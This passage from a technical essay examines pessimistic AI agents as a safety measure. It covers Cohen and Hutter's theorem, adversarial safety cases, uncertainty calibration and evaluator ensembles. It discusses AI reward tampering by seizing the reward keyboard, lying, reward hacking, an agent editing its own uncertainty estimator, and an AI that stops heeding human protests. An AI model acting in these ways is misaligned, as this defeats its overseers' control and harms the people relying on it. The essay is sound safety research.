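Suppose this weight is one in a million. To keep the failure probability to at most 1%, 1 − β must be one in a hundred million, so β is 0.99999999. The punishing model would then have to lose 99% of its weight before it could drop out of the top set. Under Bayes' rule, the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most one in a hundred, and the punishing model's weight falls only in proportion to the true model's. With β at 0.95, the formula gives an upper limit of 50,000 on the failure probability, which is uninformative because a probability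 can't exceed 1.

The agent can start from a better position if the mentor makes all the decisions for a while. Cohen and Hutter suggest treating the weights after this period as the new prior. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of one in a thousand and the punishing model with one in a million. If the mentored period raises the true model's weight to one half, the punishing model's weight rises to one in two thousand. A 1% failure probability then requires 1 − β to be one in 200,000, which is 500 times less strict than under the original prior.

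More mentoring can't help much more, because the true model's weight can at most double from there and experience in which E never happens can't change c. The fraction c depends on how much more complicated the punishing model is than the true one. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit of description, c is about one in a million for an event that takes 20 bits to describe, and about one in 10³⁰ for one that takes 100. Describing a catastrophe from scratch might take a great many bits, though fewer if the model of the world already represents people and the things that kill them.

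### What the theorem assumes

The true world has to be among the agent's world-models. For the performance results, the set of models can include every world a program could simulate, and Cohen and Hutter consider the assumption innocuous in that case. For the precedent theorem, they use models that run within fixed limits on time and memory, so the true world must run within those limits too. If it doesn't, there is no true model on which to base the punishing model. An approximate model might serve instead, but a few events to which it assigned almost no probability could reduce its weight, and that of its punishing copy, to almost nothing. This requirement is particularly difficult to meet when the agent is part of the world it models, because a complete model of that world would have to reproduce the agent's own calculations over all its models.

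E must also be easy enough to compute, because the punishing model has to check at every step whether E has just happened, and the check must fit within the same limits. The designers need only an upper bound on how much computation the check takes, as Cohen notes in a plainer account of the agent on the AI Alignment Forum (michaelcohen, 2020). His example of E is "Everyone is probably about to be dead." The check can use only the agent's own actions, observations and rewards, so the theorem does not cover a disaster that no calculation on those data could reveal.

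More seriously, the theorem covers only actions that cause E immediately. Suppose each step's reward counts 1% less than the previous step's. A risky plan gives a reward of 1 at every step but leads irreversibly to E after 100 steps, while a safe plan gives 0.5 forever. Under the punishing model, the risky plan still has a value of about 0.63, because most of its discounted reward arrives before E. If no other top model gives it a lower value, the agent chooses it. When E is one step away, every option has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent defers to the mentor. The mentor then takes the action that causes E, which the theorem does not rule out.

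The coin-flip example contains a harmless version of this. The observer would be unlikely to become 99% certain of a bias if the mentor made every choice, but always does under the agent. For a high enough β, both theorems can hold only if the mentor probably makes the choice that finally convinces the observer.

Cohen's forum post offers a partial remedy by counting "taking an action that eventually causes E" as a separate event. This event happens as soon as the agent takes the action, so the theorem applies to it. But recognizing such an action requires predicting its consequences, which may take more computation than the limits allow. More complicated events also need a higher β.

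Cohen and Hutter also show that, with the same probability as in the main theorem, the agent can't gain by making E happen, whether immediately or later, because the punishing model assigns zero reward after E. If E is a seizure of power, the agent has no reason to seize power to get more reward later. The risky plan is consistent with this result because E is a side effect of the plan and contributes nothing to its reward.

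Finally, the mentor must not cause E. This is easier than supervising the agent, which requires recognizing dangerous plans. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person might fail to see where a complicated plan leads but still be very unlikely to carry it out unprompted. They also show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, if the models can compute which actions those are. This result doesn't cover an action that the mentor takes once in a million times, and once the mentor has caused a harm without losing reward, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't repeat it.

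### Tampering with the keyboard

Cohen also gives an informal argument that pessimism discourages reward tampering. Suppose that an agent runs on a computer in Oxford, where its operators type in its rewards. The agent could form two hypotheses. One is that reward follows the operators' satisfaction with its work, and the other is that reward follows the keys pressed on a certain keyboard. The two agree as long as satisfied operators press the right keys, but they disagree about what would happen if the agent seized the keyboard. With some illustrative values:

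| | Seizing the keyboard | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Reward follows keys | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Reward follows satisfaction | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Average, with 99% weight on keys | 0.99 | 0.7 |
| Worst case | 0.05 | 0.7 |

An agent that maximizes the average seizes the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter add that an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing it once to learn which hypothesis is right. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.99 or more keeps both hypotheses in its top set and does its work.

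The keyboard hypothesis may well be true, since the reward does come from the keys. Pessimism requires only that the agent still find the satisfaction hypothesis plausible, and that depends on the operators. Each time they press the wrong key, or reward work that they would dislike if they understood it, the agent gets evidence for the keyboard hypothesis. If the two hypotheses start with equal weight and each mistake favors the keyboard hypothesis by a factor of 100, three mistakes leave the satisfaction hypothesis with a weight of about one in a million. An agent with β at 0.99 would then ignore the satisfaction hypothesis.

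The precedent theorem avoids this problem. For the agent's first interference with the keyboard, the punishing model predicts that reward follows the keys pressed, mistakes included, and drops to zero only after the interference. The operators' mistakes therefore give the agent no reason to doubt the model. But a model with such an arbitrary clause may have a tiny prior weight, so β has to be extremely high. Cohen expects the satisfaction hypothesis to deter tampering at much lower values of β than the theorem needs to rule out everyone's death. That seems right while the operators have made no mistakes, but doubtful once they have made many. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter, and they recommend demanding more rigor from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

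### Replacing exact inference with an adversary

No computer could run the general version of this agent. Cohen and Hutter's approximate algorithm evaluates every possible future up to the point where later rewards hardly matter. If rewards lose 1% of their weight per step and the agent ignores the last 1% of value, it must look 459 steps ahead. With two actions, two observations and three levels of reward, there are about 10⁴⁹⁵ such futures, and the agent must also find the correct weights for an unlimited number of models. Cohen concedes that the safety results might not hold for practical approximations, which would probably replace exact inference with current machine learning.

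In his forum post he imagined approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. A later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, turns this into a training method. An adversary network learns a world-model that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible while still predicting the recorded observations and rewards almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside this world-model. Allowing the adversary a worse fit makes the agent more pessimistic, so the size of this allowance controls pessimism, as β does.

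Cohen uses the method to outline a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system will not do some specified harm. The harm in his main example is lying. The designers supply training data in which every lie received the lowest possible reward. One explanation of the data is that people punish the lies they detect, and another is that every lie brings punishment, detected or not. Even if the first explanation is more likely, the adversary can choose the second, because it fits the data and gives a lying agent less reward. The agent can then try out lies that no human has ever encountered, and the model punishes them all. Cohen argues that this removes a common source of failure, since actions that would be new in the real world are already familiar from training. He makes the same argument about tampering with feedback, even where the likeliest model predicts punishment only for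 failed attempts. (The post also applies pessimism to a problem posed in 2021, how to get an AI system to report what it knows, by consulting many reporters and heeding the most alarming.)

The exact agent includes every sufficiently probable model automatically, whereas the adversary has to find the right one by training. If training produces another model that lowers the agent's reward but leaves some lies unpunished, the agent can learn to tell those lies. The method also needs data in which lying always led to punishment, which Cohen considers easy to provide. A lie that fooled its raters would be recorded as a rewarded answer, so a model in which every lie is punished would fit the data less well. A few such lies might fit within the adversary's allowance, but many would rule that model out. Cohen's claim is plausible for lies that the designers write themselves, but much less so for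 a capable system's own answers to questions that its raters can't check.

### Whether a safe agent would be useful

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the main practical objection in a comment on Cohen's forum post. If β is high enough for designers to be confident that the agent is safe, the agent may always defer to its mentor and so be useless. Shah credits the point to Cohen, who had written more mildly that the agent might never become "particularly superhuman" and would need more observations before it began to act. Shah compares pessimism to methods that penalize an agent for having a large impact on the world. In both cases, it is unclear whether one general rule can rule out every catastrophe and still leave an agent useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. He still thinks the idea is valuable, because much of the danger from AI would disappear if systems avoided drastic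 actions in new situations.

Taken literally, the claim that the agent would "always" defer conflicts with the theorem that the probability of deferring falls to zero for any β below 1. But the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes, and an agent that defers for a thousand years is useless in practice. With β at 0.99999999, the agent has to collect enough evidence to discard almost every model in which its next action goes badly, however odd the model, before it stops deferring. A 2003 experiment by Chris Gaskett, which Cohen and Hutter cite, also supports Shah's worry. Gaskett found that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

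Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with β at 0.99 should outperform a human mentor. They tentatively suggest that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have seen. The argument is reasonable for that value of β, but the worked bound requires a much higher one. People probably overlook far fewer patterns that their observations make 99.999999% certain.

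*Safety cases for Pessimism* returns to this problem and suggests several ways to lessen it. Designers can add training data showing that certain courses of action turn out well, which forces the adversary to treat them as safe. Cohen also cites the theorem that the agent eventually matches its mentor. This is somewhat reassuring, but the main benefit of an agent that only matches its mentor is that it saves the mentor time.

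His more promising suggestion is to make the agent pessimistic only about selected questions. It could assume the worst about whether it is lying but make ordinary estimates about everything else, including absurd possibilities such as God hating people who take ferries on Tuesdays. Most such possibilities would then no longer constrain the agent. But the approach would also lose much of the original result's appeal, because the designers would again have to name the harms they fear and provide examples of them.

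Another suggestion is to make the unwanted models more complicated, so that a less pessimistic agent can ignore them. Any preference for simple models should reduce the weight of a model with a special rule about ferries. But a model in which some subtle catastrophe brings punishment also contains a special rule, perhaps a longer one. Simplicity alone therefore does not separate useful warnings from superstitions, and lowering β to exclude the ferry model may also exclude the model that protects people.

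Cohen's last reply is that too much pessimism would make the agent fail gracefully rather than catastrophically. An agent that keeps asking for help is better than one that seizes its keyboard, provided that the mentor is available and can handle what the agent hands over. However, the obvious way for the designers to make a useless agent more useful is to lower β, and they can't tell from the theorem when they have lowered it too far.

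## Pessimism relies on the agent's own uncertainty estimates

Designers choose how heavily a pessimistic agent penalizes uncertainty, but the agent has to estimate the uncertainty itself. Jin and colleagues' theorem assumes a penalty at least as large as the error, and Cohen and Hutter's assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. Working systems have no guarantee of either. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024) describes a common approach, in which the agent trains several value networks on resampled versions of its data and uses the standard deviation of their values to estimate the spread of its error. The networks should give similar values where data are plentiful and different values where data are scarce. But they can also agree on a wrong answer, in which case the estimate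 is too small. Premise 2, that the agent's stated uncertainty bounds its error, has to hold for the options the agent ends up choosing.

### Selecting for understated uncertainty

In the earlier worked example, a pessimist with k = 2 usually rejects the best-looking of a hundred unfamiliar options. Now suppose the agent wrongly reports these options' error spread as 1 instead of 4.

| | Familiar option | Best unfamiliar option, spread reported as 4 | Best unfamiliar option, spread reported as 1 |
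|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Estimate | 10 | about 15 | about 15 |
| Actual error spread | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Estimate minus twice the reported spread | 8 | about 7 | about 13 |

The pessimist now compares 13 with 8 and takes the worse option, as it does in almost every draw. Raising k doesn't help because the reported spreads are equal, so a larger k lowers both scores by the same amount.

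The agent can also go wrong when its reported spreads are correct on average. Suppose it reports a spread of 2 for half of the unfamiliar options and 6 for the other half, while the actual spread is 4 for all of them. With k = 2, it chooses an unfamiliar option in about 87% of draws, compared with about a quarter when every report is correct. Nearly all of these mistakes involve options with a reported spread of 2. The agent rarely chooses options whose spread it overstates, so overstating some spreads doesn't offset the effect of understating others.

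Investors have long known a version of this problem. In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed choosing the portfolio with the least variance for a given expected return. This requires estimates of how much each asset's return varies and how the returns move together. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) complained that the method tends to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs and can do worse than putting equal amounts into every asset. In *Portfolio Construction by Mitigating Error Amplification*, Zhao, Chakrabarti and Muthuraman write that even small, unbiased errors can lead to a bad portfolio because the optimization amplifies them.

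El Karoui (2010), in *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs*, works out the size of the effect. If 100 unrelated assets all have returns with a variance of 1, then any combination of them whose squared weights sum to 1 also has a variance of 1. The usual estimate from 250 days of data is unbiased for any combination picked in advance, but the combination with the lowest estimated variance will have an estimate of about (1 − √(100/250))², or 0.14. An investor looking for low risk would choose that combination, although it is as risky as any other.

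In the full Markowitz problem with normally distributed returns, the computed variance of the optimal portfolio is about 1 − p/n times the true minimum, where p is the number of assets and n the number of observations. With 100 assets and 250 days of data, it is about 60% of the true minimum. El Karoui finds a larger underestimate for a broader family of distributions, and shows that the bootstrap, a standard way of measuring errors by resampling the data, generally mismeasures this bias. With 10,000 days, the computed variance would be 99% of the true minimum. More data help here because the investor's model of the returns has the right form and only its parameters are wrong.

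### Failures that no hypothesis contains

A cleaning robot might have a thousand models of what happens when it mixes two cleaning products. The models disagree about how well the mixture removes stains and how long the floor takes to dry, but none of them includes the possibility that the mixture gives off a poisonous gas. The worst case across these models is a dirty, wet floor. Making the robot more pessimistic can make it consider more of the models it has, but can't give it a model it lacks. This is why worst-case reasoning depends so heavily on realizability, the assumption that the true model is among those the agent has.

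When all of an agent's hypotheses are wrong, learning can make matters worse by making it confident in the least wrong one. In the earlier example of extremal Goodhart, option x has a true value of x − x²/100, and the agent has seen only options with x between 0 and 10. Suppose it has a thousand evenly spread observations, each with noise of 1, and considers only straight lines through zero. It will fit a slope of about 0.925 and estimate the value at x = 150 as 139, with a reported spread of about 0.8. The true value is −75, so the estimate is off by more than 250 times the reported spread. Another million observations from the same range would shrink the reported spread further but barely change the estimate.

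An agent that also considered curves of the form ax + bx² would do far better with the same data. For x = 150, its estimate would average −75, with a spread of about 60. That spread would reflect the uncertainty of extrapolating, because many different curves fit the data between 0 and 10 almost equally well. The straight-line agent's spread measures only its uncertainty about which line is best, not about whether the true relationship is a line.

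Demski and Garrabrant take this worry further in MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, where they ask whether anyone can trust a prior to predict problems with proposals that a search has optimized to look good to that same prior. They think human judgment would certainly fail in that situation, so the problem would remain even if a system judged values exactly as a person does. A prior that rates ordinary plans sensibly may therefore be unreliable about the one plan in a billion that it rates highest.

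Real agents can't use the obvious remedy of including every possible hypothesis, and have to leave almost all of them out. According to the blog post *Against strong bayesianism*, a reasoner that included them all would have to list every possible computer program, since no simpler language describes every way the universe could be. It would then have to simulate each of those universes up to the present to compare it with the evidence.

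A simpler remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis that something unforeseen will go wrong. If the agent gives this hypothesis the same weight for every option, its ranking of the options doesn't change. If it gives the hypothesis more weight for unfamiliar options, it has to judge how unfamiliar each option is, and that judgment can be wrong too. The catch-all still seems worth having, since an option's familiarity may be easier to judge than the particular ways it could fail.

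### Calibration on average and on selected options

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, its 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. Calibration describes an average over a set of cases, so it may not hold for the actions an agent chooses because they scored highest.

*Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reports simulations of ordinary 90% intervals for the option with the highest estimate. When all the options were equally good, these intervals contained the winner's true value in only 0.85% of simulated datasets. A example with a hundred options, all worth zero, shows why. An option's interval reaches down to zero only if its error is below 1.645 standard errors, which has a 95% chance for any one option. The winner has the largest error, so its interval contains zero only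 if all hundred errors are that low, and the chance of this is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. When one option really was the best and the signal was strong enough, the intervals contained the winner's value 88.8% of the time.

Statisticians can correct for this by widening every interval until all of them are likely to be right at once. The proof for a single choice relies on a bound of this kind. Neufeld and colleagues tested such a correction, the Bonferroni method, with one option worth 4, the others worth zero and noise of 1:

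| | Ordinary 90% intervals | Widened 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 85.2% | 98.3% |
| Datasets where the best option won | 93.6% | 100% |
| Datasets where another option won | 0% | 81.1% |

The percentages are how often the interval contained the winner's true value. The widened intervals contain it more than 90% of the time overall, but less than 90% of the time when the wrong option wins. An agent relying on them would be most likely to have false confidence when it had chosen badly. This is consistent with the theorem, which only limits how often the bounds fail across all datasets.

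The same problem affects conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on past cases to set a margin that will cover, say, 90% of new ones. Researchers often use a model to pick promising cases for further study, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the margin may cover far fewer than 90% of cases picked for their high predicted values. One fix is to compute the margin only from past cases that the same selection rule would have picked. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines several stricter standards for covering the picked cases, from coverage given that the rule picked a case to coverage given the exact set of cases it picked.

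The repair is practical for a company deciding which customers to call, because it can look up what happened with similar customers in the past. An agent considering an unprecedented plan has no such record. Its designers could test it on plans whose true value they know, but they would have to let it search for those plans as hard as it will search later, and they would need a way to find out the true value of whatever it picked.

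### Confidence far from the data

The usual measure of a neural network classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the most likely class. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that in ReLU networks, a very common type, this probability rises rather than falls as inputs become less like the training data.

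Their proof concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. Scaling up almost any input by ever larger factors eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score of each class changes at a constant rate. Unless the linear functions of two classes differ only by a constant, which the researchers consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, one class's lead over the others keeps growing and its probability approaches 100%.

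With two classes and a gap between their scores that grows by 0.1 per unit of distance, the network is 73% confident at a distance of 10, 99.3% at 50 and 99.995% at 100. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by a constant, only makes the network reach these confidence levels at greater distances. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs wouldn't catch these distant inputs either.

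The theorem has limits as evidence about pessimistic agents. It concerns classifiers, whereas most evaluators predict a reward, and it requires inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values can't, although Hein and colleagues note that the same technique can still find confident errors on images. The theorem also doesn't apply to all networks. They prove that radial basis function networks, which base their scores on distance from the training examples, give every class nearly equal probability far from those examples.

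Hein and colleagues also tried training networks to be unsure about noise images. Random noise wasn't enough, because the networks remained highly confident about images very close to the noise they had trained on. The researchers therefore made training search around each noise image for the point of highest confidence and lower the confidence there. This worked much better, including on photographs unrelated to the task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that provably comes to dominate the original ones far from the data. The specific failure the theorem describes can therefore be fixed, at least for classifiers.

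### Recent tests under distribution shift

Recent work shows that only some uncertainty estimates remain reliable under distribution shift, when a system receives inputs that differ from those it trained on. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, note that neural networks often give unreliable uncertainty estimates in these conditions. They propose a prior that depends on the new inputs as well as the training data, so that uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training data. They report substantial improvements on both synthetic and real data.

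*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) examines classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure. The tests include artificially corrupted photographs and a cancer-detection task with images from a different hospital system. The more the images differed from the training data, the more often the classifiers gave confident wrong answers, and the further they fell behind an ideal classifier that declines exactly the inputs it would get wrong.

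How well uncertainty tracks failure can also depend on the type of network. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tests detectors, which locate objects in pictures. When the test pictures changed from photographs to tattoos, Faster R-CNN's accuracy fell by about 76%, and its measured uncertainty nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. RT-DETRx's accuracy fell by about 69%, but its uncertainty hardly rose. A penalty based on uncertainty would therefore have grown for Faster R-CNN but hardly at all for RT-DETRx.

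Even an uncertainty estimate that stays informative may be too weak to act on. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tests a system that labels every pixel of an image. Under strong blur and noise, its accuracy score fell from 0.76 to 0.19. The probability that a randomly chosen wrong pixel had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one fell only from 0.77 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But most pixels were now wrong, and sending the most uncertain ones for review removed few of the errors.

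The most encouraging results come from new methods tested by their own developers. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) compares several ways of estimating uncertainty in models that connect images with text. Its new method kept a perfect rank correlation of 1 in all nine tests under distribution shift, and an older one did so in most. Another existing method had correlations between −1 and −0.76 on sketches, so it ranked cases almost exactly backwards. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a training method that keeps calibration error lower than most alternatives do at every level of image corruption. The method also helps a language model tested on new sets of questions. Calibration error is an average gap between confidence and accuracy, so it can be low even if the model makes a few very confident mistakes.

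None of these tests searched for inputs that combine a high score with low reported uncertainty. Blurred photographs and tattoos are unfamiliar, but nobody chose them on the basis of the model's errors. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) presents its own tests on unfamiliar inputs as a comparison between measures, and does not claim that any measure reliably detects unfamiliar inputs in general. A method that fails on tattoos is unsuitable for a pessimistic agent, but one that passes might still fail when the agent optimizes against it.

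### Whether capable agents will correct for their own ignorance

A common reply is that any agent capable enough to be dangerous must already be good at tracking its own ignorance. Science depends on this skill. For example, physicists who search for a new particle in many places demand stronger evidence in each place, because chance alone will produce a striking signal somewhere. An agent that couldn't make such allowances would keep believing its own mistaken estimates. A capable agent, the argument goes, will discount its most exciting estimates without a special penalty, and will look for a safe way to investigate a promising but uncertain plan before trying it.

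Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues in the Arbital entry on Goodhart's curse that Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction assumes the agent has the right prior and the right error variances. If either has a large flaw somewhere, a search over a very wide space of options will tend to find the flaw and magnify it. In the worked example with a prior standard deviation of 3, the agent chose the familiar option because its estimate after shrinkage was 9.5, compared with 8.6 for the unfamiliar one. If the agent wrongly thinks the unfamiliar option's error spread is 1 instead of 4, it shrinks that option's estimate only to 14 and chooses it, even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

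Yudkowsky's answer is an informal argument, and according to the entry, nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. The entry also includes a counterexample from Garrabrant in which score and value follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation. In that case, choosing the highest score is still the best way to get a high value, however wide the search. The argument therefore holds only if the flaws are large and the search can reach them.

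The reply seems strongest for factual questions on which the agent gets feedback. An agent that is overconfident about share prices or chemical reactions will lose money or spoil experiments, and can learn from that. It gets no such correction for errors that never lower its own score. A capable agent may know exactly how uncertain it is about its formal goal without knowing how far that goal differs from what people want. Arbital points out that pessimism about values rests on the hope that the first uncertainty will serve as a proxy for uncertainty about this difference, but that a wide search will find the cases where it doesn't.

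### When the agent changes its own uncertainty

An agent can reduce its uncertainty by gathering data, which ideally also corrects the mistake. If the agent in the example can run sixteen harmless, independent trials of the best-looking unfamiliar option, the spread falls from 4 to 1 and the average result comes out near 5. The option's pessimistic score is then about 3, so the agent doesn't choose it. But if all sixteen readings come from one faulty instrument, the average may stay at 15 while the reported spread falls to 1. The agent then makes the mistake in the table, even though it appears to have tested the option carefully.

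Arbital describes a more extreme case. The designers give an AI system a subtly wrong definition of human values in terms of human brains. At first the system knows little about brains, so it is unsure what its goal implies. It treats human warnings as evidence and avoids drastic actions. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that, under its definition, the best outcome is to give people heroin. It has no uncertainty left, so it no longer treats shouts of "stop!" as evidence about its goal. The definition was wrong from the start, but the system's uncertainty had kept it from acting on the error.

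Arbital raises two problems with trying to make the agent's uncertainty impossible to resolve. If no evidence can reduce the uncertainty, human protests can't either, so the agent again has no reason to listen to them. And an agent cautious enough never to underestimate the danger might not act at all. Its programmers would then be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that look safe, and the agent's search would find any flaw in their idea of a safe case.

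A more capable agent might also alter the program that estimates its uncertainty. In the example, setting every reported spread to zero would raise the unfamiliar option's score from 7 to 15. As with reward tampering, the agent has no reason to make this change if it judges plans with its current estimator, which still gives the option a 7.

An agent with no motive to weaken its estimator may still lack a motive to preserve it. MIRI makes this point about quantilizers, which have no special reason to keep the quantilizing algorithm when they improve themselves or build other agents. This concern plausibly applies to pessimists too. An agent looking for a faster estimator might adopt one that is worse on rare cases if its current estimator doesn't detect the difference. Testing replacements by the reward they earn on everyday tasks could even favor the less cautious ones, because caution often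 reduces reward on such tasks and its benefit seldom shows up there.

### Worst-case preferences that reverse over time

Agents that follow the maxmin rule can also have a positive reason to interfere with their future choices. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) illustrates this with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. The agent thinks between 15 and 45 of the 90 balls are blue. Someone draws a ball, tells the agent whether it is green, and later reveals its color. One bet pays 1 if the ball is red or green, and another pays 1 if it is blue or green.

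Before learning anything, the agent values the red-or-green bet at 1/2, because there may be only 15 green balls. It values the blue-or-green bet at 2/3, because exactly 60 balls win. If the ball is green, both bets pay the same. If it isn't, the agent updates each distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. The lowest chance of red is now 2/5, with 45 blue balls, and the lowest chance of blue is 1/3, with 15, so the agent now prefers the red-or-green bet.

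So the agent at first prefers the blue-or-green bet, but knows that whatever it hears, it will later like the other one at least as much. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. If the agent will be free to switch, it expects to end up with a bet it now values at 1/2 instead of 2/3. It would therefore pay up to 1/6 to avoid hearing whether the ball is green, or to prevent itself from switching. An agent able to edit its own program could block the switch directly. Cohen and Hutter's agent recomputes its worst case at every step, so its preferences may reverse in a similar way.

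Epstein and Schneider keep the agent's plans consistent by enlarging the set of distributions until it is "rectangular", meaning that any belief the agent entertains about the first piece of news can go with any belief it entertains about what follows. The agent can then compute the worst case one step at a time, working backwards. Epstein and Schneider prove that maxmin agents meeting their other conditions are consistent only if the set is rectangular and they update every distribution in it by Bayes' rule.

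| Worst-case value | Red or green | Blue or green |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, original set | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| After hearing "not green" | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| At the start, enlarged set | 1/2 | 4/9 |

The agent with the enlarged set prefers the red-or-green bet throughout, but to do so it must act as if it were unsure how many of the balls are red. Although it knows that exactly a third are, the enlarged set includes probabilities of red from 20% to about 56%. The value of the blue-or-green bet therefore falls from 2/3 to 4/9. Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic in this example. They find it natural in others, such as a random walk in which the agent is unsure of the odds of each step, because there its uncertainty already concerns one step at a time.

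The repair also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. If the agent were first told whether the ball is red, it would need a different set. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) also stresses that a set can be rectangular for one sequence of information and not for another. This is a minor inconvenience when the order is fixed in advance, as in the urn experiment. But an agent that chooses what to investigate next would need a set large enough for every order it might choose. Enlarging the set can lower the agent's worst-case values but never raise them, so staying consistent could make the agent even more pessimistic.

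## Errors that several evaluators share

Nguyen and colleagues' method uses an ensemble of evaluators, in this case value networks, and estimates uncertainty from how much they disagree. Ensembles are the most common source of uncertainty penalties. Their members often learn from the same data and differ only in their random initialization.

An agent can combine the scores in several ways. It can average them, which is not pessimistic. It can take the lowest score, which is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule applied to a handful of networks. Or it can average the scores and subtract a penalty that grows with their spread. Here are five evaluators' scores for three answers to a question:

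| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Scores | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 4, 5, 5, 6, 20 | 8, 9, 9, 9, 10 |
| Mean | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Minimum | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 6.4 | 2.0 | 8.4 |

If the choice is between A and B, the mean picks B because one evaluator badly overrates it, while both pessimistic rules pick A. But if C is also available, all three rules pick C because every evaluator overrates it by a similar amount.

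### Shared and individual error

The error of evaluator j on an option can be split into two parts:

e_j = c + u_j

Here c is the error that all the evaluators share, and u_j is the individual error, which averages zero across evaluators. For answer C, the shared error is 4 and the individual errors are −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Disagreement depends only on the individual errors, because adding 4 to every score doesn't change the spread.

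Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint from August 2026, work out what this means for an ensemble that averages its scores. With J evaluators whose individual errors are independent of each other and of the shared error,

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

where disagreement is the variance of the scores around their mean. Adding evaluators shrinks the contribution of individual error toward zero but leaves the shared error as large as before.

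When evaluators share more of their error, the ensemble looks more certain but is less accurate. Suppose each evaluator's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The average disagreement, measured as the variance of the evaluators' estimates around their mean, and the variance of the mean's error then always add up to σ². With five independent evaluators, disagreement averages 0.8σ² and the error variance is 0.2σ². At a correlation of 0.8, disagreement falls to 0.16σ² and the error variance rises to 0.84σ², so the typical spread is about 0.4σ while the typical error is about 0.92σ.

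Designers who knew how correlated the evaluators' errors were could scale up the reported spread to the right size on average. But the larger penalty would still fall on the options the evaluators disagree about, which are not necessarily the ones with the largest shared error.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

One might hope that a cleverer analysis of the scores would expose the shared error. Afrin and Shihab show in two lines that it can't. Let q be an option's true value and h any function that assigns a number to each option. Then

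score_j = q + e_j

score_j = (q + h) + (e_j − h)

The second line describes a world in which the true values are q + h and every evaluator's error is smaller by h. Every score is the same in both worlds, so nothing calculated from the scores can tell them apart. (Afrin and Shihab choose h to average zero over the options, because an error common to all the options wouldn't change the agent's choice.)

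Answer C might be worth 5 and overrated by 4, or it might be worth 9 and rated accurately. Its five scores fit both possibilities equally well. Training a hundred more evaluators wouldn't settle the question, since their scores would also fit both.

The argument leaves two ways to address shared errors: using evidence from outside the ensemble, or making assumptions about the form the errors take. A designer who knows that length has no value in itself can check whether all the scores rise with length, but that knowledge doesn't come from the scores. Some statistical methods correct for shared errors by assuming that a few hidden features, such as style, bias all the evaluators in a regular way, so the corrections are only as reliable as that assumption.

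### How many independent evaluators an ensemble is worth

Correlated evaluators are worth fewer than their number suggests. Averaging J of them reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as only 5/3, or about 1.7, independent evaluators. As the number of evaluators J grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 no ensemble counts as more than 2 independent evaluators.

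| Correlation between errors | 5 evaluators | 20 evaluators | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The best theoretical case for averaging evaluators comes from *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026), which compares a language model trained on the average of n reward models with one trained on the true reward. The gap in true reward between them shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, so four times as many reward models halve it. The proof assumes that reward models from different training runs are independent and, for every prompt and answer, right on average, which amounts to assuming that they share no error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues state this assumption and leave systematic bias to future work. If the evaluators' errors had a pairwise correlation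 of 0.5, the error of their average would never fall below about 71% of a single evaluator's error.

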